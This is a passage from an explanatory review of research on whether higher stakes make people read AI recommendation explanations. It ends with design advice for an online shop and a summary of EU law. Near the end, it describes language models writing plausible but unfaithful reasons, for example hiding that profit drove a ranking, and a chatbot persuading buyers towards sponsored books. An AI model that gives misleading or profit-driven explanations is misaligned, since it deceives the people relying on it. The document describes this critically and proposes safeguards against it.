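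Explanations that are hard to check may even do harm. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The research suggests that people may make worse decisions when an AI explains its recommendation than when it gives the recommendation alone. In the maze studies, the highlighted paths always exposed the AI's errors, but real explanations often don't.

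Shopping experiments with real consequences would be a better guide, but the closest ones don't test optional explanations. UNSW BusinessThink's *Finding the sweet spot for online product recommendation sales* describes a field experiment with 47,996 customers of a US retailer in late 2019. Recommendations appeared with a price, a review, both or neither. Prices and reviews are useful to a buyer, but they don't explain why the retailer recommended the product.

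In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, one group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on them. The label is a partial explanation, because it shows that the chatbot may have a commercial reason for praising a book. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, about 6 percentage points fewer than when the chatbot promoted the books without a warning or label. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

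After people chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let them choose again. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The share fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start.

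## Why weightier choices might make people read explanations, and how the studies compare

When small sums of money depended on a decision, people became more careful with an AI's suggestions in some experiments and less careful in others. Theories of effort, persuasion and surprise give reasons why people might be more willing to read an explanation when a choice matters more, but none implies that they always will.

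### Weighing the effort against the benefit

In the cost-benefit account, people read an explanation when they expect to gain more from it than it costs them. A person reads if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that reading improves the choice, L is the loss this would avoid, and c is the cost of reading, mostly time and effort.

Suppose an explanation takes 20 seconds to read and the reader values their time at €15 an hour, so c is about 8 cents. A poor lunch costs a diner €5 in money and lost pleasure. An unsuitable flat costs a tenant €50 a month, or €1,200 over a two-year lease. In both cases, the explanation has a 1% chance of leading to a better choice.

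| Choice | Chance of improving it (p) | Loss avoided (L) | Expected benefit (p × L) | Cost of reading (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | 1% | €5 | €0.05 | €0.08 |
| Two-year lease | 1% | €1,200 | €12.00 | €0.08 |
| Two-year lease, with other checks | 0.025% | €1,200 | €0.30 | €0.08 |

The diner should skip the explanation, since reading it is worthwhile only if it has at least a 1 in 60 chance of improving the choice of lunch. For the lease, a chance of 1 in 14,400 is enough, so nearly every tenant should read the explanation.

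In the last row, the tenant can also visit the flat, compare it with others and ask people who know it. Suppose a visit would expose nine in ten of the problems that the explanation could have revealed. Comparing listings exposes half of the rest, and asking the current tenant exposes half of what remains. The chance that the explanation improves the choice is then 1 in 4,000, and its expected benefit falls from €12 to €0.30.

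Reading the explanation is still worthwhile in theory, but hardly anyone could notice so small an advantage, and a longer or more confusing explanation would eliminate it. The explanation might also save the tenant a wasted visit, though that is worth far less than €1,200. A diner has fewer other ways to check the recommendation, since few people inspect a restaurant before having lunch there. The benefit of reading an explanation may therefore differ much less between the two choices than the stakes suggest.

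The cost-benefit account that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes allows for this. In it, people who don't simply accept an AI's suggestion can either check it, perhaps using an explanation, or do the task themselves. Higher stakes make both options more attractive than accepting the suggestion blindly. The paper gives the example of an important email to one's boss, for which people rarely choose a suggested automatic reply. Someone who writes their own reply has little reason to find out how the software chose its suggestion. Likewise, a tenant who takes the search seriously may look through other listings and never open the explanation.

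People have to guess at an explanation's benefit before they read it. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes a theory called the attention investment model, which holds that people will read even a demanding explanation if they think the benefits outweigh the effort and the risk of learning nothing useful. The paper also cites a finding by Bunt and colleagues that users had very little interest in explanations when they had no direct control over a system's reasoning. If users can't act on what they learn, the chance that reading will help them is close to zero, however high the stakes.

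Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper that varied in accuracy and completeness. Three of the four participants who understood the system best had received the fullest version, which the researchers had expected to overwhelm people. More complete explanations also seemed more worth the effort of reading, while people found heavily simplified ones more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. Each group had only about four people, and a researcher handed everyone the explanations. Still, the results suggest that shortening an explanation doesn't always make it seem more worth reading.

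### Selling a razor to students

Another theory, the elaboration likelihood model, describes two ways people respond to a persuasive message. They can take the central route and think about the merits of its arguments, or take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as whether they like the person recommending the product. Greater involvement should make them more likely to take the central route.

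Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, tested this on 160 students at the University of Missouri. The students looked through a booklet of 12 advertisements, including one for a made-up disposable razor called Edge. The researchers told half of them that they could choose a razor as a gift and that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The other half expected to choose a toothpaste and read that Edge was being tested only on the East Coast.

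Some students saw strong arguments for the razor, such as the claim that it gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. Others saw weak ones, such as the claim that it "floats in water with a minimum of rust". The advertisement also showed either two sports stars or two ordinary Californians. The students then rated the razor on scales from −4 to +4. The table gives the average change in their ratings, calculated from the published group averages.

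| Difference in the advertisement | Low involvement | High involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments instead of weak ones | +0.86 | +3.12 |
| Sports stars instead of ordinary people | +1.11 | −0.22 (not significant) |

Argument quality had more than three times as much effect on students who expected to choose a razor as on those who didn't, while the celebrity endorsers influenced only the students who didn't expect to choose one. Students who expected to choose were more sceptical on average because weak arguments put them off. When the arguments for the razor were strong, they rated it higher than the other students did. If explanations work in the same way, a poor reason for recommending a flat could do more harm than a poor reason for recommending a film.

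Petty and colleagues kept the product the same and randomly decided who would care about it, so differences between products could not be mistaken for effects of involvement. They made people care without high stakes, since the gift was only a razor.

But the experiment doesn't show that involvement makes people seek out more information, because the advertisement was in everyone's booklet. Students later recalled only 1.75 of its five arguments on average, and involvement didn't affect this number. More of the involved students remembered the brand name (60% against 42%), so they may have paid somewhat more attention, but the clearest effect was on how much weight they gave to the arguments.

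Celsi and Olson's *The Effects of Felt Involvement on Consumers’ Attention and Comprehension Processes* found that people who felt more involved paid more attention to advertisements. In their model, this feeling affects attention only while something, such as a price rise or a coupon, is prompting it. Imagining a flat may not be enough to make people feel involved.

Both studies concern messages about products, whereas an explanation may be about the recommender. "This flat costs €800 and is near the centre" is an argument for the flat, much like the claims about the razor. "You liked similar flats" mainly describes how the system made its choice, which may not interest someone who cares a lot about the flat. The advertising findings therefore apply best to explanations that contain facts about the item, and only once people have opened them.

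An experiment on camera recommendations suggests that careful thinkers don't always benefit most from fuller explanations. In *Argumentation-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler (2018) showed 60 students one of three kinds of explanation. The simplest described the cameras only as top-rated, another gave reasons based on the user's preferences, and the fullest gave arguments for and against each camera. Students who saw the fullest explanations were more satisfied with the system than those who saw the simplest. The researchers conclude that this benefit applied only to people who tend to think intuitively, not to those who prefer to reason things through.

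This seems to conflict with the elaboration likelihood model, but the evidence is weak. Based on the published statistics, the analysis appears to have sorted 60 people into 35 categories of intuitive thinking, which left very little data for comparing explanations within each category. The lack of a significant result for rational thinkers also doesn't show that they didn't benefit. And the experiment compared styles of thinking, not levels of involvement, so intuitive thinkers might have paid more attention if they had been spending their own money.

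### Surprise as a rival account

Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed earlier research, mainly on systems that give expert advice. They concluded that explanations matter to users who notice something anomalous, want to learn, or need specific knowledge to help solve a problem. They don't list high stakes as a reason in itself. On this view, a strange restaurant recommendation should prompt more people to ask for an explanation than a sensible recommendation of a flat. They also found that people probably won't use an explanation if getting it takes too much effort, which agrees with the cost-benefit account.

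The two accounts are easy to combine, because surprise is a sign that either the system or the user has missed something, which makes an explanation more likely to be useful. If an odd recommendation raises the chance that reading the explanation will improve a lunch from 1% to 20%, the expected benefit rises from 5 cents to €1, which exceeds the effort of reading, valued at 8 cents. The accounts differ mainly on weighty choices with unsurprising recommendations. A tenant who is recommended exactly the kind of flat they asked for should still read the explanation according to the simple cost-benefit calculation, but has no reason to if surprise is what matters. This disagreement nearly disappears if the tenant has many other ways to check the flat.

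Research on loans offers some support for the idea that unwelcome results matter. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) studied counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision, such as a higher income leading to approval of a loan. People didn't like these explanations much unless the outcome was negative, such as a refusal. The same sum could be at stake whether the lender approves or refuses the loan, so the stakes alone can't easily account for this preference. However, someone refused a loan may not be surprised, and may just have more use for the information because it could help them succeed next time.

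### The studies side by side

The table below compares the main studies that varied the stakes in some way. Its last column describes what happened as the stakes rose.

| Study | How the stakes varied | Real consequences? | What researchers measured | Result with higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Dey | Ordinary and critical situations | No | Stated importance of an answer | Higher by 0.8 on a seven-point scale |
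| Nussberger and colleagues | Mild and severe versions of the same case | No | Stated importance of explainability | Higher by 0.85 on a five-point scale |
| Keswani and colleagues | Participants' own examples | No | How much a clear explanation would raise trust | Higher by 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 5 |
| Tran and colleagues | Restaurants, tours and rented homes | No | Opening rate | No significant difference (64%, 62%, 59%) |
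| Lubos and colleagues | Recipes and apartments | No | Time taken to decide | No significant difference |
| Halimeh and colleagues | Coffee and hotels | No | Effect of wording on greener choices | No significant difference |
| Chan | Fixed bonus, or $1 if a loan was repaid | Yes | Share skipping an explanation | Higher when a hint mentioned race and gender; almost no difference when the profiles omitted them |
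| Vasconcelos and colleagues | One cent or 50 cents per correct answer | Yes, but small | Wrong suggestions accepted | Fewer |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | No payment, or gains and losses of ten cents | Yes, but small | Requests for an AI's advice | Fewer |
| Johnson | Size of bonus and severity of an invented disease | Bonus only | Wrong diagnoses accepted | More |

All three measures of stated need rose with the stakes. The results for behaviour are mixed, partly because the studies measured different things. Only two studies, one by Tran and colleagues and one by Chan, recorded whether people looked at an optional explanation, and neither found that they did so more often when more was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues measured requests for advice, and the maze and diagnosis studies measured whether people accepted mistakes. None of the studies combined large personal stakes with real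 consequences.

### How well the theories fit

The cost-benefit account fits the maze results well, because higher pay reduced blind acceptance. It fits Johnson's result less well, although people who were offered the larger bonus also had a stricter target to meet. Chan's other experiment is a bigger problem for the account, because people were willing to pay less for an explanation after learning something that should have made it more useful.

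Supporters of the account can reasonably reply that people act on the benefit they expect, and that their expectations may be wrong. But this makes the account hard to refute, since some mistaken expectation could explain almost any rate at which people open explanations. To test the account properly, researchers would need to ask people how useful they expect an explanation to be before offering it to them.

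If the elaboration likelihood model applies to recommenders, simple cues should influence people less when they feel more involved. The popularity claims in the coffee and hotel studies seem to be such cues, since they gave no reason why the item was good. They should therefore have affected the choice of coffee more than the choice of hotel, but the researchers found no significant difference. This isn't strong evidence against the model, because the studies could have missed a large difference. All the options also suited each participant about equally well, so even someone who considered them carefully might have used popularity to choose between them.

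Celsi and Olson's findings imply that people would spend more time on a weightier choice. People did so in Johnson's experiment, but they did not spend more time choosing apartments than choosing recipes. Decision time is a poor measure of attention to an explanation, though, because people can spend that time thinking about other things.

Surprise is the simplest explanation for the similar opening rates for restaurants, tours and homes. If the three prototypes made equally sensible suggestions, surprise gives no reason for the rates to differ. It also fits *Do Users Appreciate Explanations of Recommendations?*, in which people wanted explanations for films they didn't like. But neither study measured surprise, so this evidence is only suggestive. Surprise also can't explain why people call explainability more important for a deadly flu than for a mild one, since nothing in the deadly version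 is more unexpected.

### Why people's answers and their clicks differ

The simplest reason for the difference is that most experiments made the stakes imaginary but left the effort of reading real. When people rate how important an explanation would be, they imagine both the loss and the effort. When they use a prototype to find an imaginary flat, they still have to spend 20 seconds reading, but they have no real loss to avoid. In the cost-benefit formula, L is then close to zero for both the flat and the lunch, so opening rates should be about the same. The rates could still be above zero, because people may also open explanations out of curiosity. If this is right, people might well open more explanations when looking for a real home.

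Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments show how much a manipulation's strength can matter. In one, paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones didn't make them significantly more willing to withhold an answer. The researchers recognised that participants might have found the incentive weak or forgotten it, so they repeated the experiment with a reminder before every question. This time the incentive did have a significant effect. A participant who reads only once that they are moving to a new city for two years could also forget it by the time the "Why this apartment?" button appears.

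Chan's experiment partly answers this objection, because its payments were real and still didn't make people more likely to look at the explanation. But most participants probably didn't expect the explanation to affect their $1 bonus much.

Small samples may also explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. In the vaccine experiment and its companion examples, higher stakes raised ratings of explainability's importance by 0.85 points, or about 21% of the scale's range. If opening rates had risen by a similar share of their range, about 21 percentage points, Tran and colleagues would almost certainly have detected it. Ratings and clicks aren't strictly comparable, and a rise of a few percentage points could have gone undetected. But any effect on opening rates in that experiment was probably much smaller than the effect on ratings.

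When the stakes are higher, people may also use other sources of information, much as Lim and Dey's participants asked more about an emergency itself and less about the application. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people requested advice less often when they could lose money, which suggests that some preferred to rely on their own judgement. A tenant worried about noise, for example, will learn more by standing in the bedroom at rush hour than by reading why a website chose the flat.

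There may also be a gap between what people say about explanations and what they do. The Blendle news experiment showed such a gap for trivial choices, but it would have to widen with the stakes to explain the results here. It could widen if people's answers express a view about how systems should behave when the stakes are high, rather than a plan to read explanations. Similarly, few hotel guests study the fire escape plan, though they want it displayed, especially in a tall building.

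These possibilities could all be true, and the existing studies can't separate them because none compared different stakes while measuring both how much people said they needed explanations and how often the same people opened them. Researchers could adapt Petty and colleagues' method by telling a random half of the participants that they will receive a night in the hotel they pick. They could then compare how important each group says explanations are, how often each group opens one, and how often each group looks at photographs and other details.

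If imaginary stakes are the problem, participants who expect a real stay should open more explanations. If participants rely on other sources, those expecting a real stay should look at more photographs and details but open explanations about as often as everyone else. If participants call explanations important on principle, without intending to read them, those expecting a real stay should rate explanations as more important but not open more of them. The test would still involve only one night in a hotel, but participants would bear the consequences of their choice.

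## Designing explanations for light and weighty choices

Designers have to decide what to show people before researchers know how real consequences affect their interest in explanations. An online shop that recommends a €9 charging cable and a €2,200 electric bicycle has good reason to show a short explanation for both without waiting for a click. The evidence on how the two explanations should differ is much weaker, so the shop also has to consider what a mistake would cost the buyer.

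### What to show without a click

In the experiment with restaurants, tours and rented homes, only about 60% of people pressed the button to see an explanation. The rate was no higher for homes than for restaurants, so the shop can't rely on bicycle buyers to seek out an explanation just because the purchase is expensive.

Suppose 100 of the people considering the bicycle couldn't carry it up the stairs to their flat. If the shop gives the bicycle's weight only in an explanation that 60 of them open, the other 40 won't see it there. The shop should always display any fact that could make the bicycle unsuitable, and put supporting detail behind the button. The cable needs only a one-line explanation, with no button.

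There is strong evidence that many people leave optional explanations closed, but little evidence that displaying them improves people's choices. In the experiments on news avoidance, explanatory lines that were always visible didn't significantly change which article people picked.

*Normative vs Pragmatic* (Eiband, Schneider and Buschek, 2018) describes two reasons for explaining an intelligent system, which lead to different designs. If people have a right to an explanation, it should be comprehensive, but it can go on a separate help page because having the option may matter more than using it. If the aim is to help people use the system, the explanation should come in small pieces as they go along, since very few will visit the help page. The paper suggests combining the two. This is an argument and not an experimental finding, but it suits the shop, which could put a short explanation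 beside the bicycle and a full account of its ranking method on another page.

### How much detail to give

*Input or Output* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations at three levels of detail in a system that recommended Twitter posts to researchers. The basic explanation used colour to link each post to the person's interests and gave a similarity score. One click opened a grid showing how closely each interest matched each keyword in the post. Another click opened a diagram of the algorithm with a worked example. The 31 participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

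| Explanation of a recommended post | Helps me judge how well it matches my interests | Helps me judge this faster | Helps me understand the basis for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.90 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| Grid | 4.13 | 3.84 | 4.16 |
| Diagram | 3.39 | 3.13 | 3.87 |

The most detailed explanations scored significantly lower for speed than those at the other two levels. The grid did best on the other two measures, but its lead over the basic explanation was small, and Guesmi and colleagues don't report a separate test of that difference.

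Some participants also couldn't read the small figures in the diagram, and its example didn't use their own data. These faults had little to do with the diagram's level of detail, so the study is better evidence against showing people a generic diagram of an algorithm than against giving them more detail about an item.

Participants had to look closely at every explanation, so the study can't show how many would have opened the second or third level by choice. The stakes of choosing a post were also low. Guesmi and colleagues cite an earlier argument that people will spend time on an explanation when an item is expensive or risky, but the rates at which people opened explanations for rented homes don't support this.

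The cable needs only one level of explanation. For the bicycle, a visible summary and an optional table of features and alternatives would be a reasonable start, though there is little evidence that two is the right number of levels. The summary should be about the bicycle, not the shopper's profile. In the Twitter study, people found explanations of the recommended posts more helpful for judging a match than explanations of their inferred interests (3.81 against 3.44). But the explanations of interests were on a different page from the posts, which may have lowered their rating.

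### The two explanations

The explanation for the cable could be very short:

> "Fits your phone: USB-C, 2 metres long."

An explanation that identifies the connector helps a buyer avoid the most likely mistake, which is choosing the wrong one. A paragraph about the buyer's shopping history would take more effort to read than it could save.

For the bicycle, suppose the shopper has set a limit of €2,500 and said that they want to ride 15 km to work and back without charging. The shop recommends a model called the Metro:

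> "You want to ride to work and back without charging, so we looked for a range of at least 40 km. The Metro should go about 60 km on a charge and costs €2,200. It weighs 25 kg, so you may want to check that you can lift it where you plan to keep it. The Alto weighs 18 kg, but it costs €2,450 and should go only about 40 km."

The first two sentences relate the bicycle to what the shopper asked for. People choosing rented homes showed no clear preference for this kind of explanation, but it lets shoppers check the claims against their own commute and budget. In the maze experiments, explanations that were easy to check helped people reject wrong suggestions.

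The explanation includes the camera's weight, which the shopper never mentioned, because people may not know which facts will matter to them. Tintarev and Masthoff's camera experiment gives modest support for adding facts that experienced buyers consider important. In that experiment, people judged cameras less accurately from features they had chosen themselves than from a standard set.

Admitting a drawback may make an explanation less popular, since people in one film study gave higher ratings to explanations that mentioned only good points. That study measured opinions, not purchases, so it doesn't show whether mentioning drawbacks keeps people from buying the wrong thing. For an expensive bicycle, avoiding an unsuitable purchase seems worth a slightly less pleasant explanation.

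Comparing the Metro with the Alto shows the shopper that avoiding the drawback, an extra 7 kg, would mean paying €250 more and giving up about 20 km of range.

### What shopping assistants add

Shoppers increasingly describe what they want in conversation instead of ticking boxes, which makes it harder for them to see how a system has interpreted their words. In *What Did I Say Again?*, Schott, Hienert and Papenmeier (2024) studied this problem with 135 people in the United Kingdom. Participants imagined that their laptop had stopped working and told a text-based assistant what they needed in a new one. The assistant turned vague answers such as "rather small" into a range of screen sizes and recommended one laptop.

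One group saw an ordinary product page. A second saw the same page with the relevant features highlighted, and a third also saw sentences of the form "You said... So I searched for...". On a five-point scale, the third group agreed more strongly than the first that the assistant had explained its recommendation (3.96 against 3.04), which mostly confirms that people noticed the explanation. The third group also found it easier than the first to understand why the assistant had recommended the laptop (4.38 against 3.96). Highlighting alone made no significant difference.

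The sentences didn't significantly increase people's confidence in their decision or how likely they said they were to buy the laptop. The study also didn't test whether people judged the laptop more accurately. It therefore supports using this format to show how an assistant has interpreted a request, but not using it to improve choices.

About 15% of the people who saw the sentences said they stated the obvious. Most of these people had given exact requirements. Schott and colleagues suggest that explaining how the assistant interpreted vague answers may be enough. The bicycle explanation does this by stating the minimum range, which the shop had to work out from the commute, and doesn't repeat the €2,500 limit. Another 11% of this group wanted more laptops to choose from and an explanation of how they differed, which gives some support for mentioning the Alto.

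### What to offer after a rejection

Film viewers wanted explanations when a recommendation disappointed them, and users of everyday software ask questions when the software does something unexpected. The evidence that the stakes affect when people want explanations is weak, so a shop should offer help after a customer rejects a recommended product, whether the choice is light or weighty.

If a shopper rejects the cable, the shop could ask whether the connector or the length is wrong and then show another. A shopper who rejects the bicycle may have requirements that conflict. If the shopper finds the Metro too heavy and the Alto's range too short, the shop could explain that no bicycle under 20 kg has a 60 km range for less than €2,500, and ask which requirement matters least. This would help the shopper decide what to give up, which more praise for the Metro would not do.

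The shop should also show how it understood the request and let the shopper correct it. In the laptop study, 30% of participants said they were unlikely to buy the recommended model, and about a quarter of that group said the assistant had misunderstood them. One had asked for a 17-inch screen and was recommended a 16-inch one. In the Twitter study, several people said the grid had helped them find the errors behind unwanted recommendations.

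Satisfied users open explanations too, so a shopper who opens one hasn't necessarily rejected the item. The shop should offer this help when someone dismisses an item or says something is wrong.

### Letting shoppers say how much a choice matters

A product's category is a poor guide to how much help a particular buyer wants. A photographer flying to a job tomorrow may lose a day's work if a cable can't charge her laptop fast enough. The manager of a courier firm, ordering a twelfth identical bicycle, may want to know only the price and delivery date. A recommender that labels cables "low involvement" and bicycles "high involvement" would give both buyers the wrong explanation.

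An online shop could give every recommendation a "Help me compare" link that opens a fuller explanation and the alternatives. Asking shoppers to rate how important the purchase is would be less useful, because people often call explanations important without opening them. The shop should apply a click on the link only to the current purchase, since someone who compares bicycles carefully today may want a quick answer about a cable tomorrow.

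People who don't realise they need help may never use the link, so the shop should show everyone the warning about the bicycle's weight. It shouldn't use the link to identify anxious buyers and steer them towards expensive models.

There is good evidence that involvement varies between buyers of the same product, but hardly any evidence about controls like this one. Guesmi and colleagues knew of only one earlier recommender, for music, that let users choose how detailed its explanations were. The link is therefore a proposal that still needs testing.

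### Explanations that report the real reasons

A faithful explanation reports what led the system to recommend an item, while a plausible one gives reasons that sound sensible to the user, whether or not they affected the recommendation. A statement can be true of the item and still be unfaithful if it had no bearing on why the system recommended it.

Suppose the shop gives each bicycle two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it meets the shopper's requirements and one for how much profit it brings. The first score counts for 60% of the total and the second for 40%.

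| Bicycle | Fit | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro | 80 | 90 | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 90 = 84 |
| Alto | 90 | 50 | 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 |

The shop ranks the Metro first only because of its profit. Even if everything in the bicycle explanation were accurate, a shopper would wrongly conclude that the Metro was the best match. A faithful version would add that the shop also ranks bicycles by profit and that the Alto fits the shopper's requirements better.

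The shop can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing one input at a time. If removing profit changes the recommendation but the explanation never mentions profit, the explanation has left out a decisive reason. A post-hoc explanation can be faithful, but the shop can't know without checking it against what the system did.

Telling a buyer that a cable "fits your phone" is helpful even if the shop found the cable by looking at what other customers bought, as long as the shop doesn't present the fit as the reason for its ranking.

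Language models make the problem worse because they can write fluent reasons for any item in the catalogue, even a bad match. When a shopper asks a chatbot why it recommended a bicycle, the model generates a new explanation that may not reflect what produced the recommendation. The unsupported popularity claims in the coffee and hotel studies show how easily this happens.

A safer design keeps a record of the search criteria, the ranking scores and any paid placement, and uses the language model only to put that record into words. A separate check should compare each claim with the record before a shopper sees it. The laptop assistant did something similar, using fixed sentences to report the values it had used in its search.

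### Safeguards against explanations that merely sell

Labels alone may not protect shoppers from persuasive text. In the 2026 e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce how often people chose the books a chatbot promoted. The shop therefore needs rules for how it writes explanations as well as labels for advertising:

- The language model that writes about products should not know their profit margins. If profit affected the ranking, the shop should add a fixed sentence disclosing this.
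- Each explanation for an expensive item should include its most important drawback, taken from the product data or from customers' reasons for returning it.
- Claims about popularity should come from sales records.
- Managers should judge an explanation by how many satisfied owners it produces, and not by sales alone.

The shop can also have the model write explanations for bicycles that clearly don't suit a tester, such as one with a 20 km range for a 30 km commute. A useful explanation should make the tester less interested in the bicycle. If testers become keen on good and bad matches alike, the explanations are persuasive but don't help them choose.

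These rules respond to known failures, but there is no direct evidence yet that they lead shoppers to better choices.

### Testing a design with real purchases

The shop should randomly assign visitors to different versions of an explanation, then record how many open it, what they buy and whether they later regret the purchase. A confusing recommendation can also make people open the explanation, so a higher opening rate isn't enough to show that a version works better.

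Suppose 60% of visitors open the current explanation and the shop wants to detect a rise to 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the number of visitors needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.60)²

which comes to about 1,500, or roughly eight times as many people as used each prototype in the experiment with restaurants, tours and rented homes.

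The shop could measure the quality of choices by letting a random sample of buyers compare their chosen bicycle with the full range before paying, and recording how many switch. It could also count returns and ask owners after three months whether they would buy the same bicycle again. It should contact some people who bought nothing too, because return counts miss anyone put off a good bicycle by an explanation that undersold it.

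Return rates can mislead if a new explanation changes who buys. The following figures are invented:

| Per 1,000 visitors | Buy the bicycle | Return it | Keep it | Share of buyers who return it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old explanation | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| New explanation | 12 | 1 | 11 | 8% |

The new explanation prevents three returns but leads five fewer people to keep the bicycle. Some of the five may have bought a better one, while the explanation may have put others off a bicycle that suited them. The shop can find out only by following everyone it assigned to each version, including those who bought something else.

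Regret is much harder to study than clicks because few visitors buy a bicycle. Detecting a fall in returns from 10% to 8% of buyers would take about 3,200 buyers per group, or 160,000 visitors per group if 2% of visitors buy. A smaller shop could combine results with other retailers, or interview returning customers and accept a less certain answer.

### What EU law requires

Three EU laws contain relevant duties to explain. The AI Act and data protection law require explanations of certain decisions that seriously affect a person, while Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers recommender systems on online platforms whatever the stakes. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, platforms must use plain language in their terms and conditions to set out the main parameters of their recommenders and any options users have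 to change them. They must explain why users see particular suggestions, including the most significant criteria.

This duty applies to all online platforms, not just the largest (Verfassungsblog, 2023). That includes marketplaces where other traders list their goods, but generally not shops that sell only their own stock. A marketplace that gave profit 40% of the weight in its ranking would presumably have to disclose this. It would not have to write a separate explanation for each product, and the duty is the same for a cable as for a bicycle.

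The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act depends on the stakes. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and that person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

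The EU published amendments to the AI Act on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amending regulation (European Parliament and Council, 2026) left this right, set out in Article 86, unchanged and kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, so the right already applies on paper. But the regulation delayed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before those rules take effect.

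Recommending a bicycle would not normally fall under Article 86, because the shopper makes the decision. Refusing to finance it could, since Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness. However, Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often does, because it entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, describes a case in which an algorithm rated a woman's finances as too unreliable for a phone contract. Although the sum was small, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation.
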